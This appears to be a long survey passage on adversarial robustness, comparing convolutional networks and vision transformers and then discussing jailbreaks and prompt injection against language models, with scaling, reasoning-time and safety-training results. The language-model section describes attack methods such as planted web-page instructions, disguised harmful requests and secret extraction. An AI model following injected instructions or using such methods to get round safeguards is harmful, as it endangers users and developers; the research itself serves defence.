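| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 32.26% | Collapsed or unstable |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 40.27% | – |
| DeiT-S | 31.9% | 40.32% |

Adversarial training of the ResNet collapsed with AdamW, and with strong augmentation it was very unstable and sometimes collapsed. DeiT-S could learn with the convolutional recipe, but it lost 8.4 points of robust accuracy and 6.6 points of clean accuracy. Even its own recipe failed at first, leaving about 4% accuracy under 5-step PGD, because heavily augmented adversarial images were too hard to learn from. Increasing the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs raised that accuracy to about 44%.

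In the table, the result depends on the training recipe and the activation function. When both networks use the convolutional recipe, DeiT-S and the ordinary ResNet are about equal, but a ResNet with GELU leads DeiT-S by more than 8 points. When each network uses the recipe that suits it, the GELU ResNet and DeiT-S are also about equal. The well-known tie comes from this last comparison, in which the optimiser and the augmentation still differed.

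In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) argue that cutting back DeiT's training to resemble a ResNet's made the transformer underperform. DeiT normally trains for 300 epochs with more regularisation. Bai and colleagues' own longer runs support this argument on clean accuracy, with DeiT-S reaching 79.9% after 300 epochs.

Pinto and colleagues kept each family's usual training recipe and added ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that borrows GELU and other design choices from transformers. They found no clear winner. Their tests covered distribution shift, calibration and the detection of unfamiliar images, so the result bears on adversarial robustness only indirectly. It does weaken the assumption that self-attention is the reason whenever a transformer does well.

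### Why a smooth activation helps

GELU multiplies its input x by Ψ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For large inputs it behaves almost like ReLU, but its slope changes gradually near zero. If a small change to the picture moves a unit's input from −0.1 to 0.1, the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, while that of GELU rises from about 0.42 to 0.58.

Adversarial training depends on the slopes of the activation functions because the inner attack follows the gradient. If many units switch on or off during a step, the attack finds weaker adversarial examples, and the network learns less from them. Bai and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Xie and colleagues that smooth activations strengthen adversarial training.

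The nine-point gain probably overstates the usual benefit of GELU, because the ReLU baseline was weak. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *EasyRobust*, a software toolkit for training and testing robust image classifiers, report 34.9% accuracy under AutoAttack for an ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-50, and Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, report 34.1%. Both figures are close to what Bai and colleagues obtained with GELU, although Bai and colleagues tested on 50,000 images, Mao and colleagues on 5,000 and Liu and colleagues on 1,000.

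One likely reason is the number of attack steps used in training. Liu and colleagues used three steps per image, while Bai and colleagues used one, and a single long step should be most affected by gradients that change along the way. Networks with GELU seem to lose less from one-step training. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023), a ConvNeXt, which uses GELU, scored 46.4% after one-step training and 47.5% after two-step training. If this explanation is right, much of GELU's benefit in the 2021 experiment came from compensating for a weakness of one-step adversarial training. None of these studies tested this directly by training both a ReLU ResNet and a GELU ResNet with one step and with three.

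### Patch attacks

A patch attack can change a small region of an image by any amount. Bai and colleagues used one that pastes up to four textured patches over at most 10% of the image. After standard training, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy under this attack and ResNet-50 kept 19.7%, a much larger gap than under small changes to every pixel.

Augmentation explains this gap. Adding CutMix to the ResNet's training raised its accuracy under attack from 19.7% to 49.1%, plausibly because CutMix images already contain a foreign rectangle that the network must learn to handle. The ResNet reached 48.6% with all three of DeiT-S's augmentations and 52.4%, its best result, with only CutMix and RandAugment. When the attacker could paste ten patches, this best ResNet still led DeiT-S by 5.6 points.

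Here the difference in robustness should be attributed to training rather than architecture, because the ResNet's layers and activations stayed the same. All these recipes count as standard training, so the same architecture's intrinsic robustness to patches could be 19.7% or 52.4%, depending on which recipe t₀ specifies.

### Replacing only the attention

ResNet-50 and DeiT-S differ in many components, so even a perfectly matched comparison between them would not isolate the effect of attention. Singh and colleagues came closer by including an intermediate design, the isotropic ConvNeXt. Like a ViT, it turns 16 × 16 patches into tokens and passes them through a series of identical blocks at one resolution, but its blocks use convolutions instead of attention. The ordinary ConvNeXt lowers the resolution in stages.

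They also varied the stem, the part of the network that first converts pixels into features. A patch stem converts each patch separately in one layer. A convolutional stem uses several small, overlapping convolutions and adds few parameters. All the networks went through the same four training schemes, each of which adds something to the one before. The figures are accuracies under AutoAttack at 4/255:

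| Stem | Training scheme | ViT-S | Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Random starting weights, 50 epochs | 31.8% | 31.7% | 37.1% |
| Patch | Starting weights from standard training | 39.1% | 38.9% | 41.6% |
| Patch | Heavy augmentation added | 39.2% | 38.5% | 46.5% |
| Patch | 300 epochs | 44.0% | 44.2% | 48.6% |
| Convolutional | Random starting weights, 50 epochs | 34.4% | 33.5% | 37.6% |
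| Convolutional | Starting weights from standard training | 44.3% | 41.8% | 42.2% |
| Convolutional | Heavy augmentation added | 44.0% | 42.1% | 47.5% |
| Convolutional | 300 epochs | 48.1% | 45.9% | 49.5% |

Replacing attention with convolution changed robust accuracy by at most 0.7 points in networks with a patch stem. With a convolutional stem, the transformer scored 0.9 to 2.5 points higher than its convolutional counterpart. Attention may help a little in some designs, but starting from pretrained rather than random weights helped every network more.

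The ranking of ViT-S and ConvNeXt-T also depends on the training scheme, even when both networks use the same one. With convolutional stems and pretrained starting weights, ViT-S led by 2.1 points. Adding heavy augmentation put ConvNeXt-T ahead by 3.5 points. The augmentation did not improve the transformer's robust accuracy until training was six times as long, so stopping at 50 epochs would have exaggerated the convolutional network's advantage.

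Pretraining also removed one obstacle that Bai and colleagues had met. Singh and colleagues could not train a ConvNeXt with heavy augmentation from random weights, but the same augmentation worked from the first epoch when they started with weights from standard training. A collapse in training is therefore weak evidence of an architecture's limits, because different initial weights may prevent it.

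#### Attacks absent from training

The networks had been trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, but Singh and colleagues also tested them against ℓ2 attacks with a radius of 2. They included the two networks that tied in 2021, the GELU ResNet-50 and DeiT-S. Their accuracies were still close under ℓ∞ attacks, at 35.54% and 36.56%, but under ℓ2 attacks the ResNet-50 kept 18.16% and DeiT-S kept 41.40%, so the tie held only for the kind of attack used in training.

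At least part of a gap like the 23-point difference may well come from the stem rather than from attention. In the simplest training scheme, ViT-S with a patch stem had 35.5% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks and the isotropic ConvNeXt had 20.8%. With convolutional stems they had 39.2% and 40.0%, and ConvNeXt-T had 40.2%. Singh and colleagues leave open why the stem matters so much for these attacks.

The two families still differed in larger networks with convolutional stems. After 250 epochs, ConvNeXt-B led ViT-B by 56.14% to 54.66% under ℓ∞, but ViT-B led by 56.30% to 49.12% under ℓ2.

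### One transformer, two recipes

EasyRobust gives a simple measure of how much the training recipe matters. Its ViT-S/16, which has the same architecture as DeiT-S, reached 39.20% accuracy under AutoAttack. Mao and colleagues compare this with the 35.50% that Bai and colleagues reported. The EasyRobust recipe omits RandAugment and, according to Singh and colleagues, uses three attack steps in training instead of one.

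The 3.7-point difference is slightly too large because the two figures come from different test sets. Singh and colleagues tested both transformers on the same 5,000 images, using EasyRobust weights that were public before the 2025 paper, and measured 39.24% and 36.56%. This reduces the difference due to the training recipe to 2.7 points, which is still larger than the difference attention made in any of the matched pairs above.

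The EasyRobust recipe did better than the older one under ℓ∞ but worse under ℓ2, where the transformer kept 32.18% accuracy with EasyRobust and 41.40% with the older recipe. Changing the recipe with the architecture fixed shifted robustness to unseen attacks by 9 points, which is a reason for caution about the ℓ2 gap between DeiT-S and ResNet-50, since their recipes also differed.

Mao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that transformers do better than convolutional networks after adversarial training. The five most robust models in their results are all transformers, and their ViT-S/16 beat their ResNet-50 by 4.3 points. But their comparison includes no ConvNeXt, and one convolutional network, EfficientNet-B3, scored 41.72%, higher than ViT-S/16.

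### The dispute in 2026

The choice of a representative for each family has a large effect. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, an adversarially trained ViT-S scored 43.7% under AutoAttack at 4/255, well above ResNet-50's 34.1%. But ConvNeXt-S scored 54.3%, well above ViT-B's 49.7%, with 48 million parameters against 83 million. The closest contest was between ConvNeXt and Swin, a transformer that lowers the resolution in stages as ConvNeXt does:

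| Size | ConvNeXt | Swin | Swin's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, about 48 million parameters | 54.3% | 55.6% | 1.3 points |
| Base, about 84 million | 56.8% | 57.3% | 0.5 points |
| Large, about 188 million | 60.1% | 62.3% | 2.2 points |

With 1,000 test images, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so these leads are weak evidence for Swin. Augmentation, label smoothing and weight averaging together raised the small Swin from 48.7% to 55.6%, a gain several times the largest gap in the table.

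Liu and colleagues attribute some of the earlier disagreement to the perturbation radius, ε. One study found standard-trained transformers more robust and another found no advantage, but they used different values of ε. Liu and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against ε, which would also have shown that DeiT-S's lead over ResNet-50 at small radii vanished by 4/255.

By 2026 the usual summary had become more cautious. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) concludes that vision transformers often cope better than convolutional networks with natural corruptions but are just as vulnerable to adversarial attacks. That fits the evidence, but the paper attributes the tie in the 2021 experiment to matched size and training, and omits the change of activation function that produced it. Even the advantage on natural shifts is disputed, since *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*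 (2022) reports that redesigned convolutional networks outperform transformers on these shifts.

Networks with equal robustness scores can also have different weaknesses. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, attacked standard-trained networks of both kinds on CIFAR-10, and all fell to 0% accuracy at 8/255. They then filtered the attacked images to keep only the coarse patterns (low frequencies) and gradually restored the finer ones. The coarse patterns did almost no harm to convolutional networks, where most of the damage came from medium and fine detail, but they were enough to lower transformers' accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Liu and colleagues found that adversarial examples made on one family fooled the other less often than they fooled similar networks, as one would expect if the two families have different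 weaknesses.

There is still little theory about what attention contributes. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) describes the existing comparisons as largely empirical and notes that they do not analyse attention's role in adversarial training.

State-space models are a newer alternative to both families. Mamba, the best-known design, reads tokens in sequence and updates a fixed-size internal state, which takes less computation than comparing every pair of tokens. *RNN as Linear Transformer* (2025) applied the same self-supervised pretraining to a ViT, a Mamba network and a transformer with linear attention, which needs less computation than standard attention. The ViT was the most accurate on shifted versions of ImageNet, followed by Mamba and then linear attention. Adversarial robustness can't be inferred from these results, since the images were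 not adversarial. In the 2021 dispute, DeiT-S clearly beat ResNet-50 on shifted images even though the two could be made equally robust to ℓ∞ attacks. Ranking Mamba by adversarial robustness would require an experiment like Singh and colleagues', with a state-space layer in place of attention and the stem, activation function and adversarial training unchanged.

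## Language models: size, thinking time and adversarial training

Most large language models are also transformers, but the dispute about their robustness is mainly about scale. Some researchers expect larger models to resist attacks better without adversarial training. Others expect the same of reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Testing these ideas requires different definitions of an attack, a failure and a baseline from those used for images.

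Text consists of tokens (words or pieces of words) and has no natural equivalent of a small ε-ball, so a threat model usually states which part of the input the attacker controls and how many attempts or how much computation the attacker is allowed. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material the model has to process, such as a web page. In a jailbreak, the attacker writes the request and tries to get an answer the developer trained the model to refuse.

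A classifier still fails by giving a wrong label, but a chatbot usually fails by complying with a harmful request, and a person or a second model has to judge whether it did. Most papers report the attack success rate, where lower is better. If this rate counts only inputs that the model handled correctly before the attack, robust accuracy is clean accuracy times (1 − attack success rate).

The baseline is the hardest part to establish for language models, because most released models have had safety training and so don't show how the architecture behaves under standard training. Using the base model, before any fine-tuning, helps only partly. *SafeEvo* (2026) found that base models already refused 15% to 48% of harmful queries. Developers can also include safety training in pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tested two ways of doing this, which lowered the base model's attack success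 rate from 9.89% to 2.92% with one and 1.01% with the other.

### Size with and without adversarial training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, avoided much of this difficulty by turning base models into classifiers. They used ten Pythia models, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters after conversion, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. They fine-tuned each model on 20,000 ordinary examples for each of six tasks: spotting spam, judging film reviews, picking the more helpful of two conversations, picking the more harmless of two conversations, checking a password, and comparing the lengths of two words. The attacker could add a short string of tokens, chosen at random or by a gradient-guided or gradient-free search.

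All the Pythia models had the same pretraining data, so this experiment comes close to measuring intrinsic robustness, R(a, t₀), at ten sizes of one design. Size helped only on some tasks. On film reviews, the gradient-guided attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model of 6.7 billion parameters than against one of 124 million. Size made no visible difference on word length. In the Qwen2.5 models, size brought some benefit on film reviews and harmlessness but none on spam.

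More computation helped the attacker much more consistently. If κ is the attacker's computation and ρ the success rate, the results roughly follow

ρ / (1 − ρ) = 10ᵇ · κᵃ

where a and b are fitted separately for each model. Doubling the computation multiplies the odds of success by 2ᵃ. Larger models often had a smaller a, though not on every task.

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers adversarially. In each round, they attacked the current model on 200 examples, added the attacked examples to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from that pool and the clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and more rounds cut it to below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given success rate but more computation overall, because each round took more. On tasks where larger models started out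 more robust, their advantage persisted but did not grow. Size therefore seems to affect R(a, t₀) and R(a, t₁) in a similar way on those tasks, unlike the cell designs in NAS-Bench-201.

Size mattered more when the attack differed from the one in training. All the models had trained against attacks that added a string to the end of the input. When the attacker inserted the string 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the string came at the beginning, no model of any size was reliably robust.

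#### Attacker and defender computation

At first, a small amount of adversarial training greatly improves robustness. In spam classification, an attack that used 0.0001% of a Pythia model's pretraining computation succeeded about 50% of the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of the pretraining computation, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

Howe and colleagues found that the computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate grew proportionally more slowly than the computation used for adversarial training. The slope on a plot with logarithmic scales was below 1 at every model size. With a slope of 0.5, for example, a defender who uses four times as much computation forces the attacker to use only twice as much. The curves moved in the defender's favour as models grew, so Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually need less computation than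 attack, though this extrapolates from spam filters and similar classifiers. The comparison is also between training a model once and attacking a single input, so it shows how the two amounts of computation grow and not which side uses more in total.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reanalysed Howe and colleagues' data on the Pythia spam classifiers to measure how much adversarial training a classifier needs before the attack success rate falls to 10% and stays there, without losing more than 2 points of clean accuracy. Larger models reached this target using less computation as a share of their pretraining computation. They can still need more in absolute terms, as Howe and colleagues found, because their pretraining used much more. Training on random strings did not reach the target at any model size, so the quality of the inner attack matters here as it does for images.

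### Safety training as a confound

Howe and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 chat models on harmful requests, where robustness rose steadily with size. They attribute the difference to safety training, since larger models may learn more from each example. This is plausible, but they did not test the same models without safety training.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured how much training after pretraining can change one model. Tulu 3 is a family of open models with a published version for each training stage, so the architecture and pretraining stay fixed. The table gives the share of 200 harmful requests for which an attack on the 8-billion-parameter model succeeded within ten steps:

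| Latest training stage | Gradient-guided attack | Rewriting by another model | Ready-made templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 54% | 79% | 90% |

The first stage of fine-tuning lowered attack success by 50 to 69 points, and the later stages reversed much of that drop. The base model's 100% attack success rate needs cautious interpretation, since an attacker has little to overcome in a model that rarely refuses. Still, versions of one network differed so much that it is unsafe to attribute a difference between two released models to size or architecture when their training is unknown.

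Safety training can help against one attack and hurt against another. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra reinforcement learning for safety. With the extra training, the success rate fell from 98% to 75% for the rewriting attack and from 86% to 83% for templates, but rose from 36% to 67% for the gradient-guided attack. They suggest that the extra training covered only natural-sounding prompts, while a gradient-guided search produces strings unlike any of them. None of these attacks was adaptive, and adaptive attacks could succeed more often.

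The same problem affects comparisons of size. Among three Qwen2.5 chat models, the success rate of the gradient-guided attack fell from 99% at 0.5 billion parameters to 73% at 7 billion, while that of templates fell only from 99% to 94%. The gradient-guided attack also needed 20 times as much computation to succeed on half the requests. Most of that increase comes from the larger model's size rather than better resistance, because it has about 15 times as many parameters and each step of the attack therefore takes more computation.

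Studies that mix model families find weaker patterns. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Attack success was 30.8% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 62.0% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Across all seven models, attack success tended to fall as size increased (rank correlation −0.64), but with so few models this could easily be chance (p = 0.12).

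*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) separates two effects that a single success rate would combine. Across twelve models, larger ones complied with plain harmful requests much less often. Disguising the request multiplied the odds of compliance by about 6 to 18. This factor differed little between small and large models, and there is only weak evidence that larger models resisted the disguise itself any better. If the factor is 8, a model that complies with 2% of plain requests will comply with about 14% of disguised ones, and a model that complies with 20% will comply with about 67%. The second model's rate rises by far more percentage points, even though the disguise multiplies both models' odds equally.

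Commercial models show similar differences, and even less information is available about the causes. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (July 2026) gave success rates for prompt injection within 15 attempts. The rate was 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 20.0%, 30.4% and 43.9% for three versions of GPT-5.6, the most capable of which was the most robust. Outsiders can't tell whether capability, size or safety training produced that order. Some published figures also include protection outside the model. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent in May 2026 found that attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without added safeguards and 0.5% with them.

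### Longer reasoning

Developers and users can often set how much a reasoning model writes before answering, without changing its weights. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied this setting in OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. In the simplest experiments, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer.

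For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the attack success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. This pattern held for attacks that filled the passage with examples of the wrong behaviour and for attacks by another language model that learned from its failures. It also held in most cases when false instructions appeared on a web page. Forty human testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per successful attack at the lowest reasoning setting and 22.6 at the highest, though the three settings in between showed no clear trend.

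There were several exceptions:

- When the attacker could reword a harmful request freely, longer reasoning gave little protection. Zaremba and colleagues put this down to ambiguity, because the reworded request often asked for information that the model's rules arguably allow. The same kind of attacker did worse with longer reasoning when the rules were clear, which supports their explanation.
- Some prompts made the model reason less than usual and so made it easier to attack. This worked better on o1-mini than on o1-preview.
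- At most settings, the unusually long chains of reasoning had a higher attack success rate than those of median length. Some of them were unproductive loops, so a long chain is not a sign of safety in any single case.
- An attacker with access to the model's internals, and no limit on how far to alter the input's numerical representation, succeeded nearly every time.

#### Is this intrinsic robustness?

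Zaremba and colleagues did no adversarial training for the tasks they studied, but their results do not show intrinsic robustness because the o1 models had already gone through much more than standard training, including safety training. The experiments on harmful requests relied on rules the models had learned in safety training. The arithmetic experiments depended less on that training because the prompt stated the rule.

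Longer reasoning improved robustness without changing the weights, so the improvement is best called an inference-time gain rather than a training gain. Describing it requires a third variable, c, for the amount of reasoning. The experiment measured robustness R(a, t, c) at several values of c, with architecture a and training t fixed. A claim about architecture would require comparing two designs with the same training and the same amount of reasoning.

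#### Tests on other models

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on twelve open models, with reasoning limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. QwQ-32B resisted about 35% of prompt injections at the lowest limit and 75% at the highest. Its resistance to attempts to extract a secret from its instructions rose from about 60% to 80%. Resistance to harmful requests changed little, and Qwen3-8B's stayed near 70% throughout.

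The effect reversed when they counted harmful or secret text in the reasoning as a failure. On prompt injections, the robustness of one 14-billion-parameter model fell from about 90% to below 20% as the limit rose. If each token has a probability of at least p of being harmful, the chance of a failure within L tokens is at least 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ. With p = 0.0001, this lower bound is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. How much this matters depends on whether the attacker can see or exploit the reasoning. An injected instruction may do no damage if the final answer ignores it, although a leaked password does damage wherever it appears.

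Reasoning appears to help most when the model has something to work out. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested models on harmful requests whose purpose becomes clear only after combining several pieces of a long text. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss responded safely in 27.0% of cases at low reasoning effort, 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) found much less benefit from reasoning for requests that a model reads directly. In four open models, the internal state at the first reasoning token predicted fairly well whether the model would refuse. Turning reasoning on left the usual decision unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts. Where decisions changed, each model either refused more harmful requests or wrongly refused fewer harmless ones, but none did both. The study did not focus on jailbreaks,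 but it shows why a lower attack success rate alone is weak evidence of better judgement, since a model can achieve it by refusing more requests of every kind.

The effect of reasoning on safety also depends on model size. In *SafeRBench* (2025), turning reasoning on made mid-sized Qwen3 models safer, but made the smallest model and the one with 235 billion parameters less safe.

The clearest evidence that the inference-time gain depends on training comes from models that take both pictures and text. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, compared three models of similar design with different amounts of adversarial training on images. They ran PGD on the picture to force a chosen sentence, with and without an instruction to ignore any text in it. The table gives the attacker's loss after 300 steps, where a higher number means that the attacker is further from success:

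| Adversarial training | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| Moderate | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Heavy | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The instruction helped only the model with heavy adversarial training. These results are averages of two runs, and adding an instruction is not the same as reasoning for longer. But McDonald and colleagues found the same pattern in a reasoning model that combines gpt-oss with an image encoder. Longer reasoning gave it little protection against adversarial images before they adversarially fine-tuned the encoder, and substantial protection afterward.

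## How to compare methods fairly

The claim "our method is more robust" can mean at least four things, and an experiment that supports one may be irrelevant to the others. As before, R(a, t) is the robust accuracy of architecture a after training procedure t, where t₀ is standard training and t₁ is adversarial training.

| Claim | What must stay the same | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture A is intrinsically more robust than B | The standard training recipe and the data | R(A, t₀) with R(B, t₀) |
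| A responds better to adversarial training than B | Both training recipes and the data | The two training gains, alongside all four accuracies |
| Training method t is better than t′ | The architecture, the data and the computation | R(a, t) with R(a, t′), for several architectures a |
| This complete system is the most robust | The task | The robust accuracy of each whole system |

Every row also requires the same threat model, the same test pictures and equally strong attacks.

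The claim that architecture A responds better to adversarial training than architecture B is the most ambiguous. It can mean that A has higher robust accuracy after training, or that its robust accuracy increases more. An architecture that starts with zero robust accuracy can gain a lot from training and still end up less robust than the other, so comparisons should report the gain together with robust accuracy before and after training.

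Ranking complete systems requires the fewest controls but explains the least. According to *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the systems must share a task, norm, radius, attack configuration, set of test inputs and scoring rule. Their architectures and training may differ, so the ranking doesn't explain why one system ranks above another.

### Splitting a difference between architecture and training

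The numbers in this example are invented. Two architectures have these robust accuracies:

| | Standard training | Adversarial training | Training gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture A | 2% | 50% | 48 points |
| Architecture B | 20% | 45% | 25 points |

Suppose a paper compares A after standard training with B after adversarial training and finds a difference of 43 points. There are two ways to get from 2% to 45% one change at a time:

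- Changing the architecture first takes accuracy from 2% to 20%, so the architecture gets credit for +18 points and adversarial training for +25.
- Changing the training first takes accuracy from 2% to 50%, so adversarial training gets credit for +48 points and the architecture for −5.

Averaging the two orders credits the architecture with 6.5 points and the training with 36.5, for a total of 43. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. It favours neither order, but no experiment would produce a gain of 6.5 points from swapping A for B. The swap gains 18 points under standard training and loses 5 under adversarial training.

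The two answers differ because architecture and training interact. The size of the interaction is

R(B, t₁) − R(B, t₀) − R(A, t₁) + R(A, t₀) = 45 − 20 − 50 + 2 = −23 points

The interaction is the difference between the two training gains, which is also the difference between the two credits for architecture (−5 and +18). If it were zero, both orders would give the architecture the same credit, and one could reasonably say how many points it was worth. Measuring robustness on another scale, such as the odds of a correct answer, would not remove the interaction here, because any scale that preserves the order of accuracies leaves B ahead after standard training and A ahead after adversarial training.

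Publishing one number per method hides these differences because each number fills only one of the four cells. B's designers could truthfully report that B scores 20% and A scores 2%, while A's designers could truthfully report that A scores 50% and B scores 45%. A reader who saw only B's 20% and A's 50% could not tell which architecture to use under either kind of training.

Valentim and colleagues measured the same pattern under FGSM. Replacing NSGA-Net with NERO-Net raised accuracy by 6.8 points after standard training but lowered it by 4.6 after adversarial training, an average gain of 1.1. The weak PGD correlation in NAS-Bench-201 suggests that such interactions between architecture and training are common, although the correlation is weak partly because of the floor effect.

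Adding a choice between two datasets raises the number of combinations to train from four to eight, and the number of orders in which the three factors can be changed, which must be averaged over, to six. Few papers train all eight combinations, so the effects of differences in data or training settings are often attributed to something else.

### Training details

Adversarial training has many settings that papers mention only in an appendix, if at all. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) lists the settings of 21 published CIFAR-10 methods. Epochs ranged from 30 to 300 and batch sizes from 32 to 256. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update, was 0.0001 in four methods, 0.0002 in nine and 0.0005 in eight.

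Training settings can affect robust accuracy as much as many of the methods being compared. Pang and colleagues found that a slightly different weight decay could lower robust accuracy by more than 7 points. They also compared the settings in the original TRADES code with those of a later study of ordinary PGD training. The two differed in weight decay, the random starting point of the training attack, and how the network normalised its activations during that attack. Together, these differences could change robust accuracy by about 5 points.

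They then changed one setting at a time for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default: SGD with momentum | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| Adam optimiser | 83.20% | 48.87% | 44.04% |
| AdamW optimiser | 81.68% | 46.58% | 42.39% |
| Label smoothing of 0.3 | 82.51% | 54.34% | 49.24% |
| Stopping training attacks early once they succeed | 86.56% | 53.22% | 46.04% |

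Changing the optimiser to AdamW lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 6.1 points. In the last row, stopping the training attacks early raised clean accuracy by 4 points. The loss in robustness was almost zero when measured with PGD but 2.5 points with AutoAttack.

A training detail can also reverse the ranking of two architectures. With a batch size of 128, a WideResNet-34-10 had 56.60% accuracy under PGD, compared with 53.58% for the ResNet-18. With a batch size of 512 and the same learning rate, the ResNet-18 was slightly ahead, at 50.69% to 50.17%. Multiplying the learning rate by four to match the larger batch put the WideResNet back in front, at 55.49% to 53.36%. Someone who tested only the second configuration might have concluded that the larger network was no better.

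The same problem affects comparisons of architectures. For the network in *Learning Diverse-Structured Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), accuracy under 20-step PGD was 48.28% with a weight decay of 0.0003, 54.14% with 0.0005 and 49.69% with 0.0007. That spread of nearly 6 points is about as large as the one Huang, Wang and colleagues found among different WideResNet shapes with about 20 million parameters. Other optimisers scored much lower than SGD on the same network, between 37.46% and 41.12%.

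### Data and size on RobustBench

RobustBench is a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. It tests every network with AutoAttack and also lists a lower figure if anyone has found a stronger attack. These were the best scores in 2026:

| Test | Date | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | April 2026 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
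| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | April 2026 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | July 2026 | WideResNet-70-16 with MeanSparse | 95.51% | 87.28% (AutoAttack) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | July 2026 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% (AutoAttack) |

The July figures come from *VanillaBench*, which ranks networks by AutoAttack alone and notes that the newest model on the leaderboard was from 2024. The scores are therefore only the best on the leaderboard, and networks that nobody has submitted may do better.

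The leaderboard is well suited to finding a strong complete system. It is a poor basis for claims about architecture or training, because its entries differ in many ways at once. Training data is one of the most important. A WideResNet-70-16 scored 57.14% without extra pictures and 65.87% with them, in two entries from the same paper. The effect of size is visible in three other entries that share a method and 100 million generated training pictures:

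| Network | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 58.50% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 66.10% |

The small PreActResNet-18 with generated pictures therefore beats the WideResNet-70-16 without them, even though the WideResNet has more than 20 times as many parameters.

RobustBench has a column for extra data, but generated images don't count as extra data. The leading CIFAR-10 network is therefore listed as using none, although it trained on 300 million generated images. Filtering by this column does not make the comparison fair, and there is no column for training compute.

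Training can make a large difference even when the architecture is fixed. Among WideResNet-34-10 networks trained without extra or generated images, the Mądry network scores 44.04% and the best network scores 58.04%. The leaderboard does not show how much of this 14-point gain comes from better training objectives and how much comes from details such as weight decay.

The leaderboard has almost no data on intrinsic robustness. Its main CIFAR-10 table has only one reference entry for standard training, a WideResNet-28-10 with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. Readers can compare some values of R(a, t₁), but they cannot calculate training gains for most architectures or check whether the ranking would change under t₀.

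### The same attack can be a different test

Running identical attack code on every network looks fair, but the code may suit some networks better than others. MeanSparse, which appears in two rows of the table of records, is an operation added to an adversarially trained network. It suppresses small variations in the network's internal features around their average. A neural ODE block is another such addition. On RobustBench, both seemed to improve their base networks under AutoAttack:

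| Base network and addition | Base network alone | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, strongest known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16, MeanSparse | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16, MeanSparse | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16, neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16, MeanSparse | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

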